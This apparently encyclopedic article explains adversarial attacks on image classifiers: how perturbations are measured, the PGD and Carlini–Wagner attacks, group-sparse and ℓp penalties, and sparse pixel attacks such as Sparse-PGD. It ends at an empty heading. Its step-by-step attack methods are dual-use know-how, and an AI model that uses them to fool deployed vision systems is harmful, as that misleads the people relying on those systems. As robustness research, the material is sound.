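# Structured and group-sparse adversarial perturbations: how penalising the shape of an attack affects its visibility and its transfer between models

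## Adversarial perturbations and how they are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. A network that recognises a photograph of a panda may give it a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values, often by amounts that people do not notice. Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Biggio and colleagues, described the effect in 2013.

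Early attacks limited how much the image changed and left the pattern of the change to the optimiser. A structured attack also penalises the pattern, such as the number of pixels changed or how widely they are scattered. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first attack to apply such a penalty to groups of pixels. Structured attacks are often said to produce changes that are harder for people to see and that more often fool models the attacker never used. Both claims are comparative, so they depend heavily on how one measures a perturbation and counts a success.

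### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of numbers, with three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 values. Image files hold these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which is why limits on a perturbation tend to appear as fractions such as 8/255.

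Let the image be x and the perturbation be δ, an array of the same shape that holds the change to each value. The attacked image is x + δ, and its values must still lie between 0 and 1. The density of δ is the share of pixels where at least one colour channel changes, so a density of 10% means about 5,018 pixels.

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, from the array and predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone with the network can calculate how much a given score would rise if a single pixel value rose slightly. These sensitivities, one for each of the 150,528 values, make up the gradient of the score, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. To a first approximation, δ shifts the score by the sum of each value's sensitivity times its change, so many tiny changes can add up to a large shift. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of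 Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that they could obtain any label they wanted on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

### Four measures of size

Four numbers commonly summarise how large a perturbation is. The ℓ0 size counts the changed values, the ℓ1 size adds up their magnitudes, the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. Take a strip of six grey pixels, with one value each, and three ways of perturbing it:

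| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: (0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C: (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A and C have the same ℓ2 size, but C changes twice as many pixels, each by a smaller amount. A and B have the same size under all four measures, even though the changed pixels are neighbours in A and at opposite ends of the strip in B, because none of the measures depends on where the changes are. An attacker who wants the changes to be close together has to add a position-dependent term to the objective.

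For colour images, the ℓ0 count depends on whether pixels or channels are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs. Papernot and colleagues, whose earlier attack picks pixels one at a time, count each channel separately. The same perturbation can therefore have an ℓ0 figure three times as high in one paper as in another.

Limiting a perturbation's size still leaves much of its pattern undetermined. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three established ℓ1-limited attacks, which usually produce a few strong changes, and capped how far any one value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median 97% of the original success while the median peak change fell by 80%. The cap had to apply during optimisation. Clipping a finished perturbation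 instead reduced success by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could no longer move the lost change elsewhere. On ordinary models, at least, concentration seems to result more from how these optimisers work than from what a successful attack requires. Results on adversarially trained models were more mixed.

### Two standard attacks

Projected gradient ascent, usually abbreviated PGD after the descent version of the method, takes a budget as given and does as much damage as it can within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test. The attacker chooses a limit ε on the ℓ∞ size and a loss L, a number that grows as the network moves away from the true label. From a random starting point within the limit, the attack repeats the update

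x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) ).

Each step of projected gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss at the current image x′, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Since each step moves every value whose gradient is not exactly zero, the resulting perturbation is dense, covering practically the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 for training. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a single test image, the final losses were close together. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better.

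The Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the opposite end and looks for the smallest change that works. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( highest other score − score of the target class, −κ ).

The first term is the squared ℓ2 size of δ. The second falls as the score of the attacker's chosen wrong class rises relative to the other classes, and becomes constant once that class leads by a margin κ, called the confidence. When κ is zero, the second term becomes constant as soon as the target class ties for the highest score, and from then on only the size of δ matters. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the image keeps its label, and if it is too large, the size of δ has too little influence on the optimisation, so Carlini and Wagner search over 20 rounds for a small c that still succeeds. They also write the attacked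 image as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimise over w, which keeps every value in range without clipping. This method does not discourage changes to many pixels, since the ℓ2 size stays small when many values each change a little. In an ImageNet example from Xu and colleagues, the attack changes almost every 13-by-13 block of the image.

These two attacks represent two families whose results are reported differently. A fixed-budget attack uses its whole budget, so its natural measure is the share of images on which it succeeds at a given ε. A smallest-change attack eventually succeeds on nearly every image, so researchers report the mean or median size of the change it needed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, point out that these two measures cannot be compared directly. They instead search, for each image, for the smallest budget at which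 the fixed-budget attack succeeds. They also found that an attack's score depends on its implementation. The original version of one ℓ1 attack scored 90.9% on their measure of closeness to the best known result, while another library's version scored about 26%.

The families can differ widely in ℓ2 size. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values by 16/255, a usual limit in work on transfer, has an ℓ2 size of about 24. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of 0.32 to make an ImageNet network err, on somewhat larger images. The networks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a structured attack will look small compared with 24 and large compared with 0.32.

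### Targets, transfer and success rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder. The ℓ0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 48 pixels (roughly 0.05% of a 299-by-299 image) to get any error from an ImageNet network, 410 (0.5%) to reach a randomly chosen class and 5,200 (6%) to reach the least likely one. A density figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it.

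Both standard attacks need gradients, and so the attacker must hold the network's parameters. Researchers call this white-box access. Someone who wants to fool a model to which they have no such access can craft the perturbation on a source model of their own and hope that it works on the unseen one. This is transfer. (Many papers say "surrogate" for the source model and "victim" or "target" for the unseen one. The last of these has nothing to do with the target class.)

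An attack's success on its source model is a poor guide to its success on other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The plain iterative gradient-sign attack, which is projected gradient ascent without the random start, fooled its source model, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 7.5% of the time.

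Transfer also depends on how the unseen model was trained. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer attacks each batch of training images with the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a nested optimisation, in which the attack maximises the loss over perturbations and training minimises that maximum over the parameters. In their 2017 results, the wider CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 50.0% under a direct seven-step attack. Its accuracy was 86.0% when the attack came from an ordinarily trained copy of the network, but 64.2% when it came from a separately trained copy that had also undergone adversarial training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, comparing attackers who may only use undefended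 source models with attackers who may choose defended ones. The freedom to choose multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. Poor transfer from an ordinary source model may therefore reflect the choice of source as much as the perturbation.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, but papers differ in which images they include. Suppose an unseen model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and an attack makes it misclassify 30 of the other 80 while the first 20 stay wrong. The formula in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts every untargeted error, which gives a rate of 50% here. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) includes only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 37.5%.

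An attack's success rate can mislead if it counts every error, including those the model would make without the attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which counts errors this way, three simple gradient attacks score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained model, but range from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16. Because the three rates on the adversarially trained model are so similar, the errors probably come largely from images it would have misread anyway.

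### What a small norm leaves open

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Slightly rotating a 32-by-32 photograph leaves it looking much the same, but can change 3,010 of its 3,072 values, one of them by 0.87 out of a possible 1. Their online studies with 399 people also showed that changes within customary norm limits can make viewers misread a picture. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers, 27 of which used such norms in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

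A sparse perturbation with a small ℓ0 size can still change its few pixels drastically. Carlini and Wagner noted that their ℓ0 attacks on handwritten digits were noticeable, while nearly all their ℓ2 attacks were not. Xu and colleagues saw structure as a middle way between changing too many pixels and changing a few too much. That is a reasonable motive, but whether people notice structured perturbations less has to be tested with people. Numerical measures meant to approximate human judgement do not settle this. Shirian and colleagues found that their capped perturbations scored better on two learned measures of image distance, but they explicitly decline to infer that humans would fail to notice them.

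The claim about visibility also distinguishes structured perturbations from adversarial patches, which are similarly compact. A structured perturbation makes limited changes to what is already in the picture and is meant to go unnoticed, whereas a patch is not meant to be hidden. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) reproduces the example of a sticker which, placed beside a banana, makes a network report a toaster. Borji doubts that concealment matters much for security, because often nobody looks at the images an automated system receives. This is a reason to question the value of hiding a perturbation, but it does not settle which perturbations are better hidden.

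A perturbation's norm is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested against the vision transformer had success rates from 7.5% to at least 46.3%, although all used the same source model and the same limit of 16/255. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) traces transfer to three other quantities: how sensitive the unseen model is to small input changes, how closely its gradients align with the source model's, and how much the source model's loss varies from one training set to another. Transfer doesn't guarantee invisibility. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, an attack tuned for transfer fooled an adversarially trained network on only 3.6% of images and still failed a statistical test of being indistinguishable from real photographs.

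A smallest-change attack is at a particular disadvantage in transfer because it stops just past the source model's decision boundary, and the unseen model's boundary usually lies elsewhere. Demontis and colleagues therefore prefer attacks that maximise the source model's confidence in its error within the budget. These attacks transfer better but make larger changes. Raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner objective has the same effect, and Xu and colleagues note that κ is usually set to zero when transfer matters little. A structured attack with a higher κ or a larger budget than the dense attack it is compared with may transfer better even if its shape contributes nothing.

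## Why the penalty determines the shape of the perturbation

An attack that takes account of a perturbation's shape minimises an objective of the form

L(x + δ) + λ · Ω(δ).

Here L is the attack loss, defined so that it falls as the attack approaches its goal, Ω is the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. The Carlini–Wagner attack fits this form with the squared ℓ2 norm as Ω. Other choices of Ω give attacks that change few pixels or few groups. Xu and colleagues combine the squared ℓ2 norm with a group penalty.

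Some attacks limit Ω(δ) instead of adding it to the loss. In *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) survey such penalties in statistics, where the penalties act on a model's coefficients rather than on pixels. They explain that, for a convex loss, varying λ gives the same set of solutions as varying the limit, although no direct formula converts one into the other. A neural network's loss is not convex, so this equivalence is not guaranteed for attacks and serves only as a guide.

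### The cheapest way to move a linear score

The effect of Ω is easiest to see when the score is linear. Suppose the target class trails the leading class by M, and a perturbation δ closes the gap by g·δ. This is the sum of each value's gradient times its change. The attacker wants the δ that satisfies g·δ = M with the smallest penalty Ω(δ).

Every norm Ω has a dual norm Ω*, and Ω*(g) is the largest value that g·δ can reach while Ω(δ) is at most 1. It follows that g·δ can never exceed Ω*(g) · Ω(δ), so a successful perturbation must satisfy

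Ω(δ) ≥ M / Ω*(g).

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this bound for the ℓp norms. The perturbation with the smallest penalty meets the bound exactly, and the conditions for equality determine its shape.

For an ℓp norm with p above 1, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives those conditions from Hölder's inequality. Each change has the same sign as its gradient gᵢ and a magnitude proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so the perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient. As p grows, the power approaches zero and the changes approach the same size. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the value with the largest absolute gradient.

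The group lasso penalty is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the perturbation within each group. A group's contribution to the first-order gain is at most the ℓ2 norm of its gradient times the ℓ2 norm of its change. The dual norm is therefore the largest ℓ2 norm of any group's gradient, and the perturbation with the smallest penalty for a given gain changes only the group with that largest norm, in proportion to the gradient there.

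Take eight values in four groups of two, with M = 6 and

g = (3, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5).

| Penalty | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52 | 1.48 |
| ℓ2 | 0.79, 0.26 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.13 | 1.26 |
| ℓ1.5 | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.45, 0.70 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.03 | 1.31 |
| Group lasso | 0, 0 | 1.17, 1.46 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.87 |
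| ℓ1 | 2.00, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.00 |

All five perturbations move the score by 6. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the perturbation changes only the first value, which has the largest gradient. Under the group penalty, it leaves that value unchanged and alters group 2 instead, because the gradient of group 2 has an ℓ2 norm of 3.20 and that of group 1 only 3.16. Putting the whole change into group 1 would give a penalty of 1.90 instead of 1.87, so a small change in the gradient could move the perturbation to a different part of the image.

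Concentrating the perturbation also makes it larger. The group solution is about 49% larger in ℓ2 size than the smallest perturbation that works, and its peak is 1.46 rather than 0.79.

The group solution also depends on which norm the penalty uses within each group. Bach and colleagues note that the ℓ1 norm gives back the ordinary ℓ1 penalty, with no grouping effect. The ℓ∞ norm tends to make the values in a group equally large, and in the example it would change both values of group 2 by 1.33.

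An unweighted penalty also favours large groups. If every value has a gradient of the same magnitude, the gradient of a group of 100 values has an ℓ2 norm ten times that of a single value. Bach and colleagues' definition gives each group a weight, which can offset this.

The weight λ also has a threshold. Each unit of penalty can lower the loss by at most Ω*(g), so if λ is larger than Ω*(g), the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. In the example, this happens once λ exceeds 3.20. The attack in *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) uses a different penalty but has the same kind of threshold, and it begins by searching for the largest λ at which the first step is not zero.

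A network's score is only approximately linear. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that for a small enough budget ε, the loss rises by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient, but the gradient shifts over larger changes. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* found that an adversarially trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 network stayed close to linear over the whole range of perturbations used in training, while an ordinarily trained one was much less linear. Attacks therefore recompute g at every step. The steepest group may change from one step to the next, which is one reason real group-sparse perturbations usually cover several groups.

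### What a cap on each value does

The ℓ1 solution in the table could not be applied to an image, because no pixel value can change by more than 1.0 and most can change only by less. For example, a value of 0.3 can rise by at most 0.7 or fall by at most 0.3.

With every value capped at 1.0, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation becomes (1, 0 | 0.25, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0). It changes three values instead of one, and its ℓ1 size rises from 2.0 to 2.25. The group solution becomes roughly (0.56, 0.19 | 0.82, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0), and its group penalty rises from 1.87 to 1.88. Both perturbations now occupy groups 1 and 2, so the cap has removed much of the difference between them. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 solutions don't change because their values were already below 1.0.

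A tighter cap spreads the change over more values. At a cap of 0.6, the ℓ1 solution changes six of the eight values. At about 0.52, the score can rise by 6 only if every value changes by the full amount, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ solutions are the same.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove the corresponding rule for an attacker with a fixed ℓ1 budget. The best step moves the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For an image of uniformly random values, they calculate that a budget of ε changes more than 2ε values on average, over a reasonable range of budgets. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 12 would therefore change more than 24 of the 3,072 values on average.

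Earlier ℓ1 attacks fitted the perturbation to its budget first and clipped it to the pixel range afterwards. Croce and Hein show that this never uses more of the budget than an exact projection onto both limits, and often uses less. It also prevents the attack from reaching some permitted perturbations. Shirian and colleagues' perturbations became less successful when clipped after optimisation, for a similar reason.

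### Why some changes become exactly zero

On a network, an attack with a penalty of this kind typically alternates between two operations. A gradient step moves the perturbation to some array v that lowers the loss. A proximal step then replaces v with the δ that minimises

½‖δ − v‖₂² + t · Ω(δ),

where t is λ times the step size. The first term keeps δ near v, and the second lowers the penalty.

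For the ℓ1 penalty, each value can be treated separately. Let v be positive and consider a single δ. Where δ is positive, the slope of the objective is δ − v + t, which is zero at δ = v − t. That point is positive only if v is larger than t. If v is t or less, the objective rises as soon as δ leaves zero in either direction, so the minimum is at exactly zero. Negative values behave in the same way, and the result is

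δ = sign(v) · max(|v| − t, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

With a squared penalty, t · δ², the slope is δ − v + 2tδ, and setting it to zero gives δ = v / (1 + 2t). This shrinks every value by the same proportion, so only values that were already zero end up at zero. The results differ because, near zero, shrinking a change still lowers the ℓ1 penalty by t per unit, while the squared penalty falls by less per unit as the change gets smaller.

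The group version follows from one further observation. Among all changes to a group with a given ℓ2 size, the closest to v points in the same direction as v. The only thing left to choose is the size, and that is the single-value problem again. The solution, which *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) sets beside the ℓ1 formula, is

δ_G = max(1 − t / ‖v_G‖₂, 0) · v_G.

A group whose ℓ2 size is t or less becomes exactly zero, and every other group shrinks without changing direction. Suppose a gradient step on the example produces v = (0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05), and let t be 0.2. The proximal steps give:

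| Penalty | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 | 0.21, 0.07 | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| ℓ1 | 0.10, 0 | 0, 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Group lasso | 0.11, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second value of group 1 and both values of group 3 start at 0.1. Under the group penalty, the value in group 1 stays nonzero because it shares a group with a strong change, while both values in group 3 become zero. The penalty therefore makes the perturbation depend on position.

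Xu and colleagues combine the group penalty with the squared ℓ2 size, so their algorithm contains both the plain rescaling and the group threshold. In the linear example, weighting the group penalty 3.19 times as heavily as the squared ℓ2 size gives the perturbation (0.88, 0.29 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0). Half the groups stay untouched, and the peak is below 1.0. The ℓ2 size is 1.33, only 6% above the minimum, compared with 49% above it for the group penalty alone. A moderate amount of group sparsity can therefore add little to the ℓ2 size, at least when two groups are almost equally useful.

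Bach and colleagues explain that when groups overlap, the usual penalty still sets whole groups to zero, so the changed pixels are those outside the zeroed groups and need not form complete groups. For example, with suitably chosen groups of rows and columns, the changed region is always a rectangle. An attacker who wants the changed region to be a union of groups must instead write δ as a sum of perturbations, each confined to one group, and penalise the size of each. The same principle applies beyond pixels. The nuclear norm is an ℓ1 penalty on the singular values of a matrix, so it favours low-rank patterns.

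### Penalties that favour sparsity more strongly

Soft thresholding also subtracts t from the magnitude of every value it does not set to zero, including the large values that matter most to the attack. *Efficient and Robust Recovery of Sparse Signal and Image* (2017) describes this as a bias and compares several non-convex penalties that reduce it.

The most direct alternative is to count the changed values. Its proximal step, known as hard thresholding, sets v to zero if |v| is below √(2t) and otherwise leaves it as it is. An intermediate option is the ℓ1/2 quasinorm, for which the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the magnitudes. (It is only a quasinorm because it violates the triangle inequality.) Its proximal step has an explicit formula, which Sadiku and colleagues use in their attack. With the objective written as above, values up to 1.5 · t^(2/3) become zero, and larger ones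 become

δ = ⅔ v · (1 + cos(2π/3 − ⅔ arccos((t/4) · (|v|/3)^(−3/2)))).

Under the ℓ1/2 rule, a value just above the cut-off keeps two thirds of its magnitude, and larger values keep more. Weak changes are therefore not left as very small non-zero values, whereas soft thresholding can leave them that way. If t is set separately for each rule so that all three have a cut-off of 0.2, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.10 under soft thresholding, 0.25 under the ℓ1/2 rule and 0.30 under hard thresholding.

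But these penalties do little to discourage large changes. A pure count does nothing to discourage them. Without a cap, changing the seventh value of the example by 12 gets the same penalty as changing the first by 2. With a cap of 1.0 on each value, a successful attack must change at least three values. Changing the first, fourth and seventh by 1.0 each minimises the count, but the total change is 3.0, whereas minimising the ℓ1 penalty would give a total of 2.25. Sadiku and colleagues remark that the ℓ1/2 penalty alone gives very sparse perturbations that tend to be large and easy to see. Their attack uses it only to choose pixels, then switches to an ℓ2 penalty on the chosen ones.

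Convexity is a weaker reason to prefer the ℓ1 penalty for attacks than in most statistical problems. In those problems it is a strong reason, because any local minimum is then the best solution overall, but a network's loss is non-convex whatever the penalty. A convex penalty is also not always the better way to obtain a sparse solution. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) proves that iterative methods with convex penalties, including soft thresholding, can in the worst case do less well than solutions with fewer non-zero values. This result does not establish which penalty works better on a typical image.

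### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An attacker can choose a value of p between 1 and 2 instead of combining penalties. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, tried p = 1.5 for a related purpose, showing users which visible changes would make an adversarially trained classifier choose another class. The ℓ1 limit produced isolated pixels in unnatural colours, the ℓ2 limit altered the background, and the ℓ1.5 limit concentrated the changes on the object.

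Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged versions of 94 images. They marked the ℓ1.5 versions as subtle yet understandable 49.1% of the time, compared with 41.5% for ℓ2 and 34.7% for ℓ1. This gives some support to an intermediate norm, but the changes were meant to be seen, so the result cannot be applied to hidden perturbations.

Their algorithm, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, handles any p above 1 and takes account of the pixel range. At each step it sets the magnitude of each change to

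min( room left in that pixel value, (|gᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)) ),

with μ chosen to respect the budget. This is the power rule from the linear case with a cap added. The algorithm then moves part of the way from the current image towards the one this step gives.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used the same algorithm to compare values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus p = 1.01. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. For every combination, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original level. This makes the perturbations comparable in effect, which using the same numerical budget throughout would not have done.

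Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity with two indices that ignore negligible changes. The Gini index rises as the total change becomes less evenly distributed. The Hoyer measure is based on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm, and runs from 0 when all values are equal to 1 when only one is non-zero. They also introduced three measures of smoothness. Two compare a perturbation with blurred or low-pass-filtered versions of itself, and the third measures how well each pixel can be predicted from the slopes around it.

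Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The p with the best balance was the one at which the lowest of the five scores was highest, after each measure was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For convolutional networks this was about 1.3. For transformers it was usually 1.4 to 1.5 but varied more. Swin-T v2, for example, averaged 1.3 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training. The overall recommendation is a p between 1.3 and 1.5.

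The peak in sparsity is surprising because, in the eight-value example without caps, the Hoyer measure rises steadily as p falls, from 0.23 at p = 2 to 0.49 at 1.5, 0.66 at 1.3 and 1 at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to a change of algorithm, because they used Croce and Hein's method at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every other p. Their text is inconsistent about which method gives sparser results near p = 1, although by their count Auto-Frank-Wolfe changes fewer pixels for most models.

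The change of algorithm cannot be the whole explanation, since the peak lies between 1.01 and 2, where every point comes from Auto-Frank-Wolfe. The limit on how much each pixel can change may contribute by spreading the change, as in the example. The algorithm's averaging may also contribute, because if successive steps pick different pixels, the changes to earlier pixels shrink but do not return to zero. The study tests neither possibility directly.

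A small p also did not guarantee that few pixels changed. Attacks with p near 1 altered a large share of the image against the transformers and almost all of it against adversarially trained models.

The smoothness results also call for some caution. All three measures, as the study defines them, depend on a perturbation's strength as well as its pattern, so doubling every value makes it count as less smooth. Perturbations at low p tend to have higher peaks, which may explain some of their poor smoothness. The best p also depends on the rescaling, which treats the full range of each measure as equally important, however small the absolute differences. The study also included no controlled test in which people viewed the images.

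No ℓp norm depends on where the changes are, so any smoothness that Duhme and colleagues found must have come from the networks' gradients and from how evenly the attack spread its changes.

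## Attacks that change few individual pixels

An attacker can limit how many pixels change without limiting how much each one changes. To first order, the best new colour for a chosen pixel is then at a corner of the colour range, with each channel set to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the target score's gradient. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradients for those channels are 2, −1 and 0.5. Raising red to 1 adds 1.6 to the score, lowering green to 0 adds 0.5, and raising blue to 1 adds 0.05. Together, these changes turn the pixel pure magenta. The eight corners are black, white and six fully saturated colours. The limit also doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so the attack typically produces scattered, saturated dots.

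These few dots make a large perturbation. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each channel of 50 pixels to a random end of that range would give an ℓ2 size of about 7. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed an average of 0.32 on ImageNet. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) note in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* that such pixels can differ sharply from their surroundings, which makes them easy to see.

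The hard part is choosing which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, but there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. Finding the smallest set that fools the model is NP-hard in general, so practical attacks approximate it, and they differ mainly in how they search.

### How the search for pixels developed

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues (2016) uses gradients to rank input values by their influence on the classes and changes the most influential first. It becomes slow on large images. Su, Vargas and Sakurai's one-pixel attack (2019) does not use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate positions and colours, combines them into new candidates, and selects those that bring the model closer to an error.

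SparseFool, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), treats the decision boundary near the image as flat and minimises the perturbation's ℓ1 norm instead of the number of changed pixels. These approximations make it fast, but the attacker cannot set the number of changed pixels directly, and it works only for untargeted attacks.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts projected gradient ascent to attacks that change at most k pixels. Its method, PGD0, takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and resets the rest to their original values. A pixel outside the set starts each step with no accumulated change, so it can enter only if a single step changes it more than many steps have changed a pixel already in the set. This helps explain why PGD0 often gets stuck with a poor set.

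GreedyFool (Dong and colleagues, 2020) first adds pixels with large gradients to the perturbation until the attack succeeds, then removes any that are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues observed that the greedy choices can leave it in a poor local solution.

In the same year Fan and colleagues proposed perturbation factorisation, or SAPF, which represents each change as the product of a binary choice (change this pixel or not) and a magnitude. The attacker sets the number of pixels to change, k, and the algorithm optimises both factors together. To keep the choices binary, it searches for points that lie both in a cube and on the sphere through the cube's corners, because only the corners lie in both. The method is slow and hard to tune. When Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) ran it on ImageNet in *SAIF*, it took 1,142 seconds per image and failed at every budget they tried. Later attacks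 kept the factorisation but used different solvers.

### Sparse-PGD step by step

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, store two arrays. The first, p, holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, including pixels that are currently left alone. The second, m̃, holds one real-valued score per pixel. The perturbation is δ = p ⊙ m, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the mask m is 1 at k pixels and 0 elsewhere. From a random start, the attack repeats these steps:

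1. Pass each score through the sigmoid function s, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Set m to 1 at the k highest scores and to 0 everywhere else.
2. Compute the loss at x + p ⊙ m, and its gradient G with respect to δ.
3. Update the magnitudes by p ← Π(p + α · sign(G ⊙ m)), where Π clips the result to the valid pixel range.
4. Update the scores by m̃ ← m̃ + β · d, where d is G ⊙ p ⊙ s′(m̃), summed over the colour channels and scaled to an ℓ2 size of 1.
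5. Stop if the model errs. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, draw new random scores.

The product of G and p in step 4 estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied a pixel's stored change in full. Strictly, the scores have no useful gradient, because picking the top k is a step function that is flat almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu therefore apply the selection when they build the image but leave it out when they compute the derivative.

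The separate mask solves PGD0's problem. A promising pixel can gain score over many iterations while it is switched off, and it enters the mask once it ranks among the top k. The size of a pixel's change no longer decides whether it is selected, so the changes can become large immediately. With the usual α of 0.25, four steps in the same direction are enough to move any value to the end of its range.

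Step 3 as written is the projected variant, which updates the magnitudes of only the k selected pixels. All other pixels keep their existing change, which may still be the random initial value. The unprojected variant replaces m with s(m̃) in that step. Since the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the sign, every pixel moves in the direction of its own gradient. Unselected pixels therefore already have a sensible colour if they are selected later, although the attack computed that gradient while they were masked out. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at exploiting a given set of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring new sets.

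Neither variant is consistently stronger. Zhong and Liu therefore combine both with Sparse-RS, the random search that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *Sparse-RS* (2020). Sparse-RS swaps randomly chosen pixels in and out, gives each new one a random corner colour, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. The combination, called sparse-AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. (Sparse-PGD also has a version that masks whole groups of pixels, which belongs with the group attacks.)

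### Two other mechanisms: σ-zero and SAIF

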